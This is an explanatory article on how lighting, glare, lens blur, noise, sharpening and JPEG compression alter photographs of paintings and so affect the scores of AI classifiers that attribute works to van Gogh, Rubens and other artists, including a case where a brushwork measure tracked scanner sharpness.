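# How image capture affects classifiers that attribute paintings: lighting, scale, colour and degraded photographs

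## What does an attribution classifier learn from, and what is it later given?

An attribution classifier is a computer program that scores how likely an image is to show the work of a particular artist. It works only from a digital photograph or scan of the painting. Art historians settle authorship through close looking by people who know the artist well (connoisseurship), records of past ownership (provenance), and laboratory study of pigments, canvas and panel. Since about 2000, computer scientists have tried to add measurements of the picture surface to that evidence. Early programs computed brushwork statistics that researchers had designed by hand. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn from examples what to measure. Companies now sell the results to owners and auction houses.

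The program's only input is a photograph, so two photographs of the same painting can get different scores. Light, lens, camera or scanner, colour processing, resizing and file compression, together called the capture conditions, all affect the pixels. How much they matter depends on which photographs the program learned from and how much the new one differs from them.

### Building the classifier

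Developers start with two sets of images: a positive set of works that scholars accept as the artist's, and a negative set (some authors say "contrast set") of works by other people. In *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers*, Schaerf, Popovici and Postma (2023) gathered 654 images of paintings by Vincent van Gogh and checked them against the standard catalogue raisonné, the scholarly list of an artist's accepted works. Their negative set contained 69 imitations, including copies and known forgeries, and 600 "proxies", paintings by artists such as Cézanne and Matisse who worked in a similar style.

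What a classifier learns depends on its negative examples. When these were a mixture of proxies and imitations, the best network overall, EfficientNetB5, correctly classified 97.5% of the proxies but only 52.7% of the imitations, which is close to chance. The team then dropped the proxies and trained against 137 imitations, which raised another network, Swin-Tiny, from 53% to 84% accuracy on imitations. Half of those 137 images came from auction archives, so they may differ from the other images in how they were photographed as well as in the paintings they show.

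Most networks accept only small square inputs, commonly 224 or 256 pixels on a side, and shrinking a whole painting to that size would wipe out the brushwork. Developers therefore cut each image into patches and classify them separately. Schaerf and colleagues divided an image into a four-by-four grid if its shorter side exceeded 1024 pixels and a two-by-two grid if it fell between 512 and 1024, and added one central crop of the whole. *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries* (Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure, which gave 21, 5 or 1 patches per image. Under this rule, the amount of canvas a patch covers depends on the image's pixel dimensions, not the size of the painting. A large museum file of a landscape yields patches of foliage and sky, while a thumbnail of the same landscape yields one patch containing the whole composition.

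In *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (2025), Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues, working for the firm Art Discovery, rescaled every image to about 5 pixels per millimetre of painting before cutting it into tiles 512 pixels wide. Each tile therefore covers an area roughly ten centimetres square, whatever file it came from. Their 141 works by Rubens and others gave 12,385 tiles.

Next the program has to turn pixels into features, the numbers on which it bases a decision. Hand-designed features are the easier kind to follow. In *Geometric Tight Frame Based Stylometry for Art Authentication of van Gogh Paintings*, Liu, Chan and Yao (2014) took 79 museum scans, 64 of van Goghs and 15 of works by others, and converted them to grey. They passed 18 small filters, each a three-by-three grid of weights, over every scan. One filter averages neighbouring pixels, and the rest respond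 to brightness differences in horizontal, vertical or diagonal directions. For each filter they recorded the mean response, the standard deviation, and the share of responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, which gave 54 numbers per painting. A selection procedure cut these to five, chosen so that the van Goghs cluster tightly and the other works scatter. Liu and colleagues report that earlier researchers did much the same with wavelets, which split an image into detail at several scales and orientations.

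How a painting is photographed can affect such numbers. One of the filters has weights 1, 2, 1 down its left column, zeros in the middle and −1, −2, −1 on the right, all divided by 16. Where brightness drops by 100 levels from one pixel to the next, at the edge of a dark stroke, the filter returns 25. If a soft lens spreads the same drop evenly over four pixel steps, the largest response to the same stroke halves to 12.5.

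Liu and colleagues classified 70 of the 79 paintings (88.61%) correctly using the five features. That is only six more than the 64 (81%) they would have got right by labelling every painting a van Gogh.

A neural network replaces the fixed filters with many layers of filters whose weights change during training. Developers usually take a network that has already learned to sort everyday photographs, put a single output in place of its last layer, and carry on training with patches of paintings. The output s lies between 0 and 1, the label y is 1 for the positive set and 0 for the negative, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

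−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

Any pattern of pixels that helps to separate the two sets lowers the loss, whether it comes from the artist's brushwork or the photographer's lighting. Schaerf and colleagues tried freezing the layers pretrained on everyday photographs, but they got their best results when every layer could change. This meant that even the earliest filters could adapt to whatever the training reproductions had in common.

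### From patch scores to a verdict

The usual score for a painting is the mean of its patch scores, S = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. The program accepts the attribution if S exceeds a threshold, which may be 0.5 or a value that the developers tune on a separate group of works. Afifi and colleagues averaged over five networks as well as over patches, and tuned their threshold to 0.6080. They tested the National Gallery's *Samson and Delilah*, whose attribution to Rubens some commercial verdicts contradict. Their program classified 255 of 380 patches as Rubens and accepted the attribution, because the mean score was 0.6547.

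Averaging the scores of 380 tiles largely cancels the random errors in each, but an error that all the tiles share remains in the mean at full size. Capture conditions tend to produce shared errors, since one lens and one colour setting affect the whole picture. *Samson and Delilah* scored 0.047 above the threshold, so a photograph that lowered every tile's score by 0.05 would have reversed the result.

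The score is also easy to misread. Art Recognition, a Swiss company that sells such analyses, describes it in its *FAQs* as the model's confidence in its own classification. In Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you*, Kiersten Thamm explains that a score of 85.7% measures how strongly an image matches a category in the training set, and can't be read as an 85.7% chance that the artist painted the picture unless the scores have been shown to be calibrated. If they are calibrated, verdicts at 80% are right about 80% of the time.

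Many systems also return a heat map, a coloured overlay on the painting that shows either each region's score or its influence on the network's output. *Analysis of Dutch Master Paintings with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Frank and Frank, 2020) colours regions by score, from red for a likely Rembrandt to blue for a likely other hand, and leaves grey the regions with too little visual variety to analyse. Another technique, Grad-CAM, colours regions by influence. When Frank and Frank applied it to the face in Rembrandt's portrait of Johannes Wtenbogaert, it highlighted the brightest areas, which showed where the network was responding but not what it was responding to. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues, 2025) uses "heat map" in both senses.

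On either kind of map, a defect in the photograph can look like a feature of the painting. Frank and Frank list several explanations for a blue region in the Wtenbogaert portrait besides the work of an assistant, including heavy restoration and retouching of the digital photograph to remove a patch of glare.

### Where the photographs come from

Developers train on whatever images they can get. Ostmeyer and colleagues reused a public set that other researchers had gathered from Wikimedia Commons, with 126 van Goghs and 212 works by similar painters, and added 19 forgeries. *Handcrafted Feature-Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings* (2026) describes a set of 290 images from open-access collections, including those of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the Ashmolean and the Royal Collection Trust. Other projects download images from WikiArt, a website of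 art reproductions. Picture agencies also license files, and some older files in circulation are scans of film transparencies whose colours may have faded.

Schaerf and colleagues consider WikiArt's attributions less reliable than those in a catalogue raisonné. Using a catalogue solves that problem, but it does not make the images consistent. All of their own images showed accepted works, yet resolution still varied between reproductions.

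The images that clients send in come from different sources than the training images. Holland's *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*, for CNN, reports that Art Recognition's customers are often owners hoping to sell little-studied paintings inherited from relatives. It also describes a Swiss auction house that relied on the firm's research to back the sale of three works in 2024. Popovici and colleagues count galleries, insurers and attorneys among the expected users. Art Recognition asks for sharp images of at least 3000 × 4000 pixels, shot straight on in even natural light without flash, and accepts smartphone pictures that meet those conditions. The physical resolution of an image with the minimum pixel count depends on the size of the painting. A canvas of 60 by 80 centimetres gets 50 pixels per centimetre, and one three times as wide and high gets about 17.

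A network may learn from studio photographs and museum scans and then have to attribute a painting from a photograph taken in a hallway. Art Recognition says in *Our Technology* that it trains on extra copies of each image with altered contrast, hue and luminosity, so that the choice of camera matters less.

### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. If x is an image and y is its label, "by the artist" or "not by the artist", the training data follow a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which describes how often each kind of image appears with each label. The images that arrive later, with their true labels, follow P_test(x, y). The shift occurs when P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y), and a classifier that is accurate under one distribution may not be accurate under the other.

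For paintings it helps to open the expression up. Let w stand for a painting and c for capture conditions. Then

P(x, y) = Σ P(x | w, c) · P(c | w) · P(w, y),

where the sum runs over all paintings and all capture conditions. The factor P(w, y) describes which paintings turn up and who made them, P(c | w) describes how people photograph each one, and P(x | w, c) describes the image that results. A change in either of the first two shifts the distribution, but they call for different remedies.

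*Head of a Young Man*, an accepted early Rubens, illustrates a change in which paintings the classifier is given. The ensemble of Afifi and colleagues gave it a score of 0.4310 and rejected it, which they attribute partly to a training set that consisted mostly of mature, many-figured compositions and had few close-up head studies. A better photograph of the painting would not add head studies to the training set. Capture conditions affect only P(c | w), because they change the image but not the painting or its author. If museum photographers shot most of the positives and auction houses most of the negatives, P(c | w) also differs between the two labels in training, and photographic style becomes a confounding factor, correlated with the label but unrelated to authorship.

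In *Enhancing Authorship Attribution with Synthetic Paintings*, Loures, Hosken and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much a classifier's performance can drop when the source of its images changes. They used an image generator to produce 100 imitations of each of seven British painters of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random patch by the artist above a random patch by someone else, where 0.5 means guessing. Classifiers trained and tested on generated images scored above 0.98 for every painter. Classifiers trained on generated images and tested on real paintings scored as low as 0.5354, for Thomas Barker, although the one for Gainsborough Dupont still scored 0.9878.

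In Barker's case, a classifier that learned from real paintings reached 0.9593 on the same held-out works, which shows that the paintings were recognisable and that the training source made the difference. The shift was from generated images to real paintings, not from one camera to another, and each painter had only one held-out work, so the figures do not measure the size of a camera effect. They do show that a classifier can score almost perfectly on images from one source and close to chance on images from another.

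### What a held-out test can show

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set of images kept out of training. Patches cut from one photograph of a painting share the painting's pigments and subject, as well as the characteristics of the photograph. If some of these patches are used for training and others for testing, the classifier can score well by recognising the painting or the photograph rather than the artist.

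In *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human–Robot Collaborative Paintings*, Chen and Alves-Oliveira (2026) cut 15 paintings, seven by one artist and eight by a robot arm, into 136,977 patches with 50% overlap, so neighbouring patches share half their pixels. A random split would have put half of a test patch into the training data. They instead treated the painting as the statistical unit, training on 14 paintings, testing on the fifteenth, and repeating this until they had tested on every painting. Accuracy was 88.8% on patches and 86.7% on paintings, or 13 of 15. Even these figures are probably too high, because in each round they kept the version of the network that did best on the held-out painting.

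Schaerf and colleagues likewise assign whole paintings to training, validation or test, and Afifi and colleagues divided their works before cutting any tiles. Samples are much smaller when counted in paintings. The Rubens test set contained 1,236 tiles but only 14 paintings, so the reported accuracy of about 85% corresponds to 12 correct attributions, and one more mistake would have lowered it by about seven percentage points. The split also has to be made by painting rather than by image file, because a collection may contain two different reproductions of a popular picture.

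Splitting by painting does not, however, correct for characteristics shared by all images from one source. Suppose a network's positives came from museums and its negatives from old auction listings, and it learned only to classify sharp pictures as genuine. It would pass a test on held-out pictures from the same sources, because they follow the same pattern, but it would reject a real van Gogh in a blurred phone picture and accept a sharp photograph of a copy. The test estimates accuracy under P_train, so it does not detect this error.

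This arose in the drawings study, where every image for three of the artists, Thomas Sully, William Trost Richards and James McNeill Whistler, came from the Metropolitan Museum, so the test drawings shared an institution's imaging with the training drawings. Chen and Alves-Oliveira scanned all their paintings on a flatbed at identical settings, so the classifier could not use differences in scanning to identify the artist. Their accuracy is therefore established only for that set-up, and the experiment does not show how a phone camera would affect it.

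To test whether a classifier is affected by how a painting was photographed, developers need photographs from a source not used in training, or a second photograph of a painting the classifier has already scored. Popovici, who runs Art Recognition, and colleagues ask developers to disclose how their models respond to changes in resolution, lighting and type of camera. Accuracy on held-out images from the training collection does not measure this.

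## How do lighting, lens and file processing change the image of a painting?

A classifier receives a painting as a grid of pixels, each holding one number for red, one for green and one for blue. When the painting is photographed, light from a lamp reflects off the paint and passes through a lens onto a sensor, and software turns the sensor's readings into a file. Each stage alters the numbers differently. A dimmer lamp lowers all of them, while a slightly soft lens weakens only the detail that changes over a few pixels.

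### The image equation

The value of a pixel depends on the light falling on the surface, the fraction of that light the surface reflects, and the sensitivity of the sensor. *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric* (2020) expresses this as an integral over the visible spectrum, from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. For computation, a sum over sampled wavelengths replaces the integral:

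ρₖ ≈ Σ E(λ) S(λ) Qₖ(λ) Δλ

Here ρₖ is the value in channel k (red, green or blue), E is the strength of the light at wavelength λ, S is the reflectance of the paint, Qₖ is the sensitivity of that channel, and Δλ is the spacing between wavelengths. The calculation in *Designing a physically-feasible colour filter to make a camera more colorimetric* (2020) uses 31 wavelengths.

Because the light and the paint's reflectance multiply, a pale paint in dim light and a darker paint in strong light can give the same red, green and blue values. Doubling the light doubles every pixel value and every difference between neighbouring pixels. This would double the mean and standard deviation of the responses for each of Liu and colleagues' filters, unless the program first evened out brightness, but it would leave the share of outlying responses unchanged. A lamp with a different spectrum changes the balance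 between the colour channels, which is a colour error rather than a change in texture.

The equation assumes a matte surface, one that looks equally bright from every direction, and it leaves out the angle at which the light arrives. Adding angle and gloss gives, for a single lamp and a point p on the painting,

ρₖ(p) ≈ cos θ(p) · Σ E(λ) S(λ) Qₖ(λ) Δλ + g(p) · Σ E(λ) Qₖ(λ) Δλ

where θ(p) is the angle between the direction of the lamp and a line standing perpendicular to the paint at that point. The second sum describes gloss, and g(p) is the strength of the mirror-like reflection that reaches the lens. It does not contain S, because this light bounces off the top surface without entering the paint and so keeps the colour of the lamp.

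### Light from the side and light from the front

The cosine explains why the same brushstroke can stand out in one photograph and vanish in another. The table gives the brightness of each side of a ridge of matte paint when flat paint nearby has a brightness of 100. Each side slopes at 5°, and the ridge runs at right angles to the direction of the light.

| Lighting | Side facing the first lamp | Side facing away |
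|---|---|---|
| One lamp beside the camera | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Two equal lamps, left and right, 45° from the surface | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| One lamp, 45° from the surface | 108 | 91 |
| One lamp, 5° from the surface | 199 | 0 |

When two lamps light a painting from opposite sides, each side of a ridge of paint gains almost exactly as much light from one lamp as it loses from the other, so the ridge disappears in the photograph unless its colour differs from its surroundings. A lamp beside the camera also flattens the ridge, because both sides tilt away from the lamp by the same small angle.

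*Lighting Methods for Photographing Museum Objects* (Bigras, Choquette and Powell, 2010), a Canadian Conservation Institute manual, describes "normal light" as two identical lamps, one on each side of the camera, no more than about 35–45° from the plane of the painting. Raking light uses one lamp at about 5°, which brings out raised paint, cracks and brushstrokes. The Government of Canada's training video *Lighting Techniques for Photographing Heritage Objects* describes normal light as the most common type in heritage institutions and notes that it conceals texture. Standard museum photographs therefore train a classifier mostly on differences in colour and tone between strokes, and little on their relief.

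When an owner photographs a painting beside a window, the light comes from one side and creates shading that the training images lack. This shading depends on the direction of the brushstrokes. Light from the left gives a vertical ridge of paint one bright side and one dark side but leaves a horizontal ridge nearly invisible, and light from above does the reverse. Liu's filters and the wavelet methods measure horizontal and vertical detail separately, so they could return different brushwork statistics for the same painting lit from two directions. Side light can also reveal the canvas weave through thin paint, as in an example in the Hamilton Kerr Institute's *Lighting Techniques*.

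Raking photographs are hard to repeat. The National Gallery's *Raking Light* explains that the lamp's exact position is often difficult to record, and that light from a single direction may miss something important. The Library of Congress' *Digital Imaging Workflow for Treatment Documentation* deals with this by fixing the lamp's angle, noting its height and always lighting from the top or left. Brightness also varies across the picture, because light weakens with the square of the distance from the lamp. Bigras and colleagues allow a variation of two-tenths of a stop across a painting of average size, and up to half a stop across a large one. At half a stop, one corner receives about 41% more light than another, so patches from the two corners differ in brightness even though the photograph is within tolerance.

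Heumiller, Chui and Williams (2025), in *Evaluation of Reflectance Transformation Imaging vs. Photogrammetry for Characterizing Painting Surfaces*, recorded how much the appearance of one painting can vary with lighting alone. They took 160 photographs of Rembrandt's *Man with a Sheet of Music* from a fixed camera, moving the flash to a new angle each time but keeping its distance constant. Software then described each pixel with nine coefficients per colour channel, which let a viewer relight the panel from any direction. An ordinary image file stores one value per channel for each pixel. In CODART's *On AI and Connoisseurship* (2023), the Rubens scholar Nils Büttner objects that a photograph flattens the relief of an oil painting, and he suggests that future classifiers could take in relief by varying the light. Relighting would not fully isolate the relief, because how light or dark the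 paint is still affects the result. Photometric stereo, a related technique, separates the two by estimating the paint's reflectance and the slope of its surface at each point from photographs lit from different directions.

Art Recognition asks for even natural light without flash, which would avoid the strongest side shading. Museum practice differs, as Bigras and colleagues advise against natural light and recommend at least two tungsten or flash lamps in a room that can be darkened.

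### Glare and varnish

A smooth varnish with a typical refractive index of 1.5 reflects about 4% of the light that strikes it head-on. Paint scatters light in all directions, but varnish reflects that 4% in one direction, and a camera in its path can record a patch of glare far brighter than anything in the picture. Glare appears wherever the surface faces halfway between the lamp and the lens. If the flash is on the camera, flat varnish facing the lens produces glare. If the lamp is at 45°, only surfaces tilted by 22.5° produce it, so flat areas stay clear while the steep sides of thick brushstrokes may glint.

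Faint glare adds a haze of light that reduces contrast in the dark areas of a picture. Suppose two dark strokes send the camera 2% and 6% of the light that would give pure white, and the haze raises them to 6% and 10%. Standard file encoding, which brightens shadows, would place the original strokes about 28 levels apart on the 0 to 255 scale, but the hazy ones only about 19 apart. The same haze makes little difference in pale areas. Strong glare is worse because it pushes pixels to the maximum value, which erases the differences between them. Conservation Wiki's *Specular illumination* describes this clipping as a loss of data, although conservators sometimes create such highlights on purpose to study surface texture. Bigras and colleagues illustrate this use with a sixteenth-century portrait on stone, whose brushstrokes and damage stand out in the mirror-like reflection.

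The varnish itself affects the amount of haze. In *The Role of Varnishes in Modifying Light Reflection from Rough Surfaces*, researchers coated roughened glass plates with two varnishes. Both reduced the light scattered at wide angles. Only the varnish with small resin molecules also reduced scattering close to the angle of mirror reflection, because the other, a polymer, left the broader undulations of the glass in place. *Exploring the Optical Properties of Picture Varnishes Using Imaging Techniques* also found that the resin of lower molecular weight levelled the surface better. Ground glass is a simple stand-in for paint, and neither experiment involved a classifier. Still, the results suggest that a painting photographed under the same lamps before and after revarnishing could show different contrast in its dark passages. The optical model of Berns and De La Rie, in *The Effect of the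 Refractive Index of a Varnish*, also predicts higher contrast and a wider range of colours after varnishing.

Photographers can remove most glare with polarising filters, placing one on each lamp and another on the lens, turned at right angles to those on the lamps. Light reflected from the varnish keeps its polarisation, so the lens filter blocks it. Light scattered inside the paint largely loses its polarisation, so part of it passes through. Dasal (2026) describes this cross-polarisation as a standard technique for glossy objects. According to Bigras and colleagues, it also increases contrast and colour saturation, and can reduce the light by four stops, to a sixteenth. Polarised and unpolarised photographs of the same painting may therefore differ in the quantities a classifier measures, even if both are good photographs.

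Published standards do not settle which method to use. ISO (2017), the international standards body, includes paintings in its guidance on digitising flat originals, but warns that complex surfaces and highly reflective elements may need special lighting that the guidance does not cover.

### Lens blur

Every lens spreads the light from each point of a painting over a small spot on the sensor, which averages neighbouring details together. Poor focus and camera shake widen the spot. Many lenses also focus on a curved surface, so the corners of a flat painting are blurred when the centre is sharp. A program that cuts the photograph into patches then receives sharp patches from the middle and blurred ones from the edges.

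Closing the aperture brings more depth into focus, but it also blurs fine detail through diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a small opening. Heumiller and colleagues worked at f/9 because earlier tests had shown it was the sharpest setting for their lens and sensor, which has pixels 3.76 thousandths of a millimetre wide. By the textbook formula for green light and a perfect lens, a pattern that repeats every four pixels keeps about 59% of its contrast at f/9 and about 10% at f/22. Focusing close lowers both figures. A photographer who chooses f/22 to keep more of the painting in focus can therefore lose most of the finest brushwork even when the focus is accurate.

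To follow blur through to a classifier it helps to sort detail by spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats per pixel. A pattern that repeats every four pixels has a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold has 0.5. A common model treats blur as a weighted average with bell-shaped (Gaussian) weights, whose width is a standard deviation σ, in pixels. Blur of this kind multiplies the strength, or amplitude, of a pattern of frequency f by

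H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²).

With σ = 0.5 and f = 0.25, the exponent is −2 × 9.87 × 0.25 × 0.0625, or −0.308. H is therefore 0.73, so the pattern keeps 73% of its amplitude. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the pattern keeps 54% of its energy. These figures apply to blur in the lens; blurring a finished file in software gives slightly different ones.

| Pattern repeats every | Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Amplitude kept | Energy kept |
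|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.05 | 99% | 98% |
| 8 pixels | 0.125 | 93% | 86% |
| 4 pixels | 0.25 | 73% | 54% |
| 2 pixels | 0.5 | 29% | 8% |

Someone checking the photograph may see nothing wrong. If an image 8,000 pixels wide fills a screen 2,000 pixels wide, the screen cannot show patterns that repeat more often than every eight original pixels, and the patterns it can show have kept at least 93% of their amplitude.

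A classifier that works on patches at full size does receive the finer patterns. In Heumiller and colleagues' photographs, each pixel covers 0.031 millimetres of the panel, so a four-pixel pattern corresponds to very fine marks, about an eighth of a millimetre across. If such a texture dominated a patch, half a pixel of blur would cut the standard deviation of a filter's responses by 27%. If the artist and an imitator differed by less than that on the same measure, the blur could cause the classifier to reject a genuine painting. Real paint mixes coarse and fine patterns, so the loss would normally fall between the values in the table. Blur this slight would have almost no effect on a program that relied on composition or large shapes.

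For neural networks, the formula gives the change in the input but not in the score. Later layers may ignore or amplify a loss in one band of frequencies, depending on what they learned to use in training, so only testing the network can show how the score changes.

### Noise, sharpening and tone

Two exposures of the same painting differ even with perfect optics. *Spectral Sensitivity Estimation Without a Camera* (2023) notes that the image equation omits the camera's electronics and that real pixel values always contain noise. *Visibility Constrained Wide-band Illumination Spectrum Design for Seeing-in-the-Dark* (2023) simulates this noise by combining a Poisson distribution, which describes the random arrival of light, with noise sampled from a real sensor. Under the Poisson distribution, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects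 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Dark paint, weak lamps and small sensors therefore give noisier images, and raising the camera's sensitivity setting does not supply the missing light.

Blur weakens fine detail and noise adds false detail, so noise can mask the effect of blur on measurements. If the brushwork in a sharp photograph has a standard deviation of 4 levels at a four-pixel scale, half a pixel of blur reduces it to 2.9. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 then brings the total back to 4, since independent variations add as squares. A program that measured only energy would treat the two photographs as equal, although nearly half of the energy in the second was noise.

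The camera's software then processes the readings. *Novel Paradigms in the Cultural Heritage Digitization with Self and Custom-Built Equipment* gives the usual order: conversion to digital values, demosaicking, white balance, colour correction, denoising and sharpening, and gamma encoding. Demosaicking uses neighbouring pixels to estimate the two colours that each pixel did not record, which softens fine colour detail. Denoising smooths small variations and can remove faint brushwork.

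Sharpening does the opposite, boosting fine patterns, including noise. A common method subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original, then adds a fraction of the difference back to the original. This cannot simply undo lens blur. With the same half-pixel blur, sharpening with a blurred copy of σ = 1 and a fraction of 0.51 restores the four-pixel pattern to 100% of its amplitude, but raises the eight-pixel pattern to 105% and the two-pixel pattern to only 44%. The result may look as crisp as the sharp photograph but have a different balance of coarse and fine detail. Sharpening also leaves light and dark fringes along the edges of strokes.

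Gamma encoding changes contrast according to brightness. With a typical curve, a rise from 5% to 6% of full brightness becomes a step of about 6 levels, while a rise from 80% to 81% becomes a step of about 1. This strengthens the texture of strokes in shadow and weakens it in highlights. Phones and editing programs often add further curves to make pictures livelier. Heumiller and colleagues applied a linear curve, with no further tonal adjustment or sharpening, to the photogrammetry images they used to build a three-dimensional model of the panel. Their files would therefore differ in fine detail from a phone picture even if both cameras had received the same light. Kallir (2026), in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?*, objects more broadly that image quality depends on the photographer's skill, equipment and lighting.

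### JPEG compression

Most photographs that circulate are JPEG files, which save space by discarding information. The encoder divides the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, so they are the most likely to round to zero. Colour usually loses more detail than brightness, because many encoders also store it at half the resolution.

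JPEG compression rounds the strength of each pattern in a block of pixels to a multiple of a fixed step. In the JPEG standard's example table, which common software uses at quality 50, the step is 24 for a stripe that repeats every four pixels. A stripe with a strength of 14 is therefore rounded up to 24 and becomes much stronger than it was. If half a pixel of lens blur had first reduced its strength by 27%, to 10.3, it would be rounded to 0 and disappear. At quality 90 the step is about 5, and the stripe survives with or without the blur.

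Saving a JPEG in another format does not restore the information that rounding removed. Bigras and colleagues see no advantage in converting a JPEG to TIFF, which is normally uncompressed, unless someone plans to edit it repeatedly. They recommend keeping the file in the format the camera first recorded. RAW files, which store the sensor's readings before processing, retain the most information, but an owner who has only a JPEG from an old auction listing cannot recover the RAW file from it.

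## Can a classifier learn the scanner instead of the painter?

A classifier can learn the scanner. The best-documented case comes from the first large effort to study Vincent van Gogh's brushwork by computer. Researchers at Princeton University devised a measure that seemed to separate copies from originals by how hesitantly the painter had worked. When the museums supplied images from a new scanner, the measure separated the new images from the older ones instead. The researchers traced the cause to differences in sharpness, then commissioned a small set of paintings to check whether their methods still worked when every image was made in the same way.

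### The shared van Gogh images

Museums seldom give outsiders scans of their paintings because they fear unauthorised reproductions. *The Van Gogh Project* (Sipics, 2009) describes how Rick Johnson, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, secured an exception in 2005 through a deal with the Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam. That museum and the Kröller-Müller Museum then gave several university teams access to a shared collection. *Image Processing for Artist Identification* (Johnson, Hendriks and colleagues, 2008) reports that it contained 101 high-resolution grey-scale scans. Teams from Princeton, Penn State and Maastricht took part in a first workshop in Amsterdam in May 2007, and a second followed in October 2008.

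According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, specialists had consistently attributed 82 of the 101 paintings to van Gogh and 6 to other artists with a similar style, and had questioned the remaining 13. Popular Science's *Leggo My Van Gogh* (2008) reports that the Penn State team trained its model on 23 accepted van Goghs, cut into 2.5-inch squares, and ran it on the other 78 scans. The Princeton team analysed 76 paintings of fairly secure authorship and classified 82% of them correctly. At most 19 of those 76 could have been by other artists, so a program that always answered "van Gogh" would have scored at least 75%.

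In *Detection of Forgery in Paintings Using Supervised Learning*, Polatkan, Jafarpour and colleagues explain that the image files were scanned from 8-by-10-inch Ektachromes, a type of colour transparency, in the museums' archives. The paintings were either on display or locked away, and photographing more than 130 of them again would have been expensive and disruptive. Each file therefore depended on both the camera that exposed the film and the scanner that digitised it, and either could lose detail.

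### Fine detail as a sign of hesitation

The Princeton team started from a wavelet transform, which gives a number, called a coefficient, for each place, scale and direction in an image. A large coefficient means that the image changes abruptly there. The square of a coefficient is its energy. The team took the median energy at each of the two finest scales, and Polatkan and colleagues later averaged the two medians into a single "hesitancy index":

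hesitancy index = ½ × (median energy at the finest scale + median energy at the second-finest scale)

The few strongest edges, such as the outline of a figure, barely affect a median, so the index mostly reflects the texture of ordinary areas of paint.

In the first set of scans, copies had much higher values than originals. Shannon Hughes, a member of the team, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the extra detail probably came from "tiny fluctuations and wobbles" in the hand of someone working slowly from another picture. If so, higher values indicated more hesitant painting, whoever the painter was.

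Some genuine van Goghs also seemed to fit. The plot of the index labels two paintings in which van Gogh went over his brushstrokes after they had dried, and one he copied from a picture by Jean-François Millet. Hesitant brushwork is plausible in all three. Because the index seemed to follow the manner of painting even within one artist's work, the team had some reason to think it measured something real.

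The producers of PBS's *Art Authentication* (2008) then tested the methods by asking Charlotte Caspers, a specialist in reconstructing historical paintings, to copy van Gogh's *The Reaper*. She worked for two days from her own digital photographs because the museum does not let artists paint in front of the originals. The producers had her copy photographed in colour, scanned the photograph in black and white, and placed the scan among scans of five genuine van Goghs, each identified only by a catalogue number. The Princeton, Penn State and Maastricht teams had less than a week to find the copy, numbered F687, and all three did.

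The Maastricht team had also looked for excess detail. Its leader, Eric Postma, told PBS that a forger tries too hard and paints too many strokes. His program found ten times as many overlapping strokes in a forgery sold by the dealer Otto Wacker as in van Gogh's painting of his bedroom. Both readings depend on the extra detail being in the paint, but a sharper photograph of the same paint would also contain more detail.

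### The new scanner

For the second workshop, the museums added more van Goghs and another copy. The Princeton team's earlier methods failed to separate the new copy from the new originals and put all the added paintings in a cluster of their own. Polatkan and colleagues found that the new files were sharper because the paintings had been scanned with a different scanner.

The index is very sensitive to such a difference. Its finest scale covers patterns that repeat roughly every two to four pixels, and the next covers those that repeat every four to eight. By the lens blur formula given earlier, blur with a standard deviation of half a pixel removes 46% to 92% of the energy at the finest scale and 14% to 46% at the next. This would lower the index considerably and make the painter appear more fluent.

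Replacing the scanner explained the cluster but not the earlier successes, since Polatkan and colleagues say that blur varied even under uniform scanning conditions. They presume that this variation came from differences in the age and quality of the museums' Ektachrome film, but they did not test this.

### Measuring the blur

To find out whether sharpness had gone along with authenticity in the older data, the group needed a number for it. It adapted a published method that applies the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, to a square portion of the image at three levels. The Haar transform compares neighbouring pixels, then neighbouring blocks of pixels. A crisp edge shows up most strongly at the finest level and a blurred one at the coarser levels. From maps of these edges the method derives one blur coefficient b for each colour channel, and the group combined the three:

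blur index = √(b_red² + b_green² + b_blue²)

A higher value means a blurrier image. The group tested the index by adding to images artificial blur, some of it simulating movement, at several strengths too slight to see with the naked eye. The index correctly recovered the strength of the blur.

In the television set, the five genuine van Goghs had blur indices of 0.6543, 0.8989, 0.9250, 0.9846 and 0.9891. The copy scored 0.0973, about a seventh of the lowest of these, although the same scanner had digitised all six. The copy was newly painted, so its photograph must also have been new, whereas the originals' transparencies presumably came from the archive.

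The first workshop's data had the same flaw. Both copies, along with a van Gogh that the index rated as hesitant, ranked among the seven sharpest of 76 images. If sharpness were unrelated to authenticity, the chance of both copies ranking in the top seven would be about 1 in 136. This is only a rough guide, because nobody chose the cut-off of seven in advance, but Polatkan and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the hesitancy index and the blur index.

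This weakens the evidence from the three correct answers on television. If the teams had guessed at random and independently, all three would have been right once in 216 attempts on average. But they analysed the same six files, one of which was far sharper than the rest, and that difference could explain all three answers if every method responded to sharpness. The Princeton researchers suspected that blur had "unfairly assisted" their own team and others, but they did not test the other teams' programs.

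The blur index alone does not settle the question, because soft edges in an image can come from the lens or film, or from the way the artist painted. Adding known blur to a picture shows that the index responds to blur, but not that two different paintings photographed equally well would get the same value. Some of the gap between Caspers's copy and the van Goghs could therefore come from how she painted. The cluster of new scans is harder to explain this way, since it contained genuine works as well as a copy.

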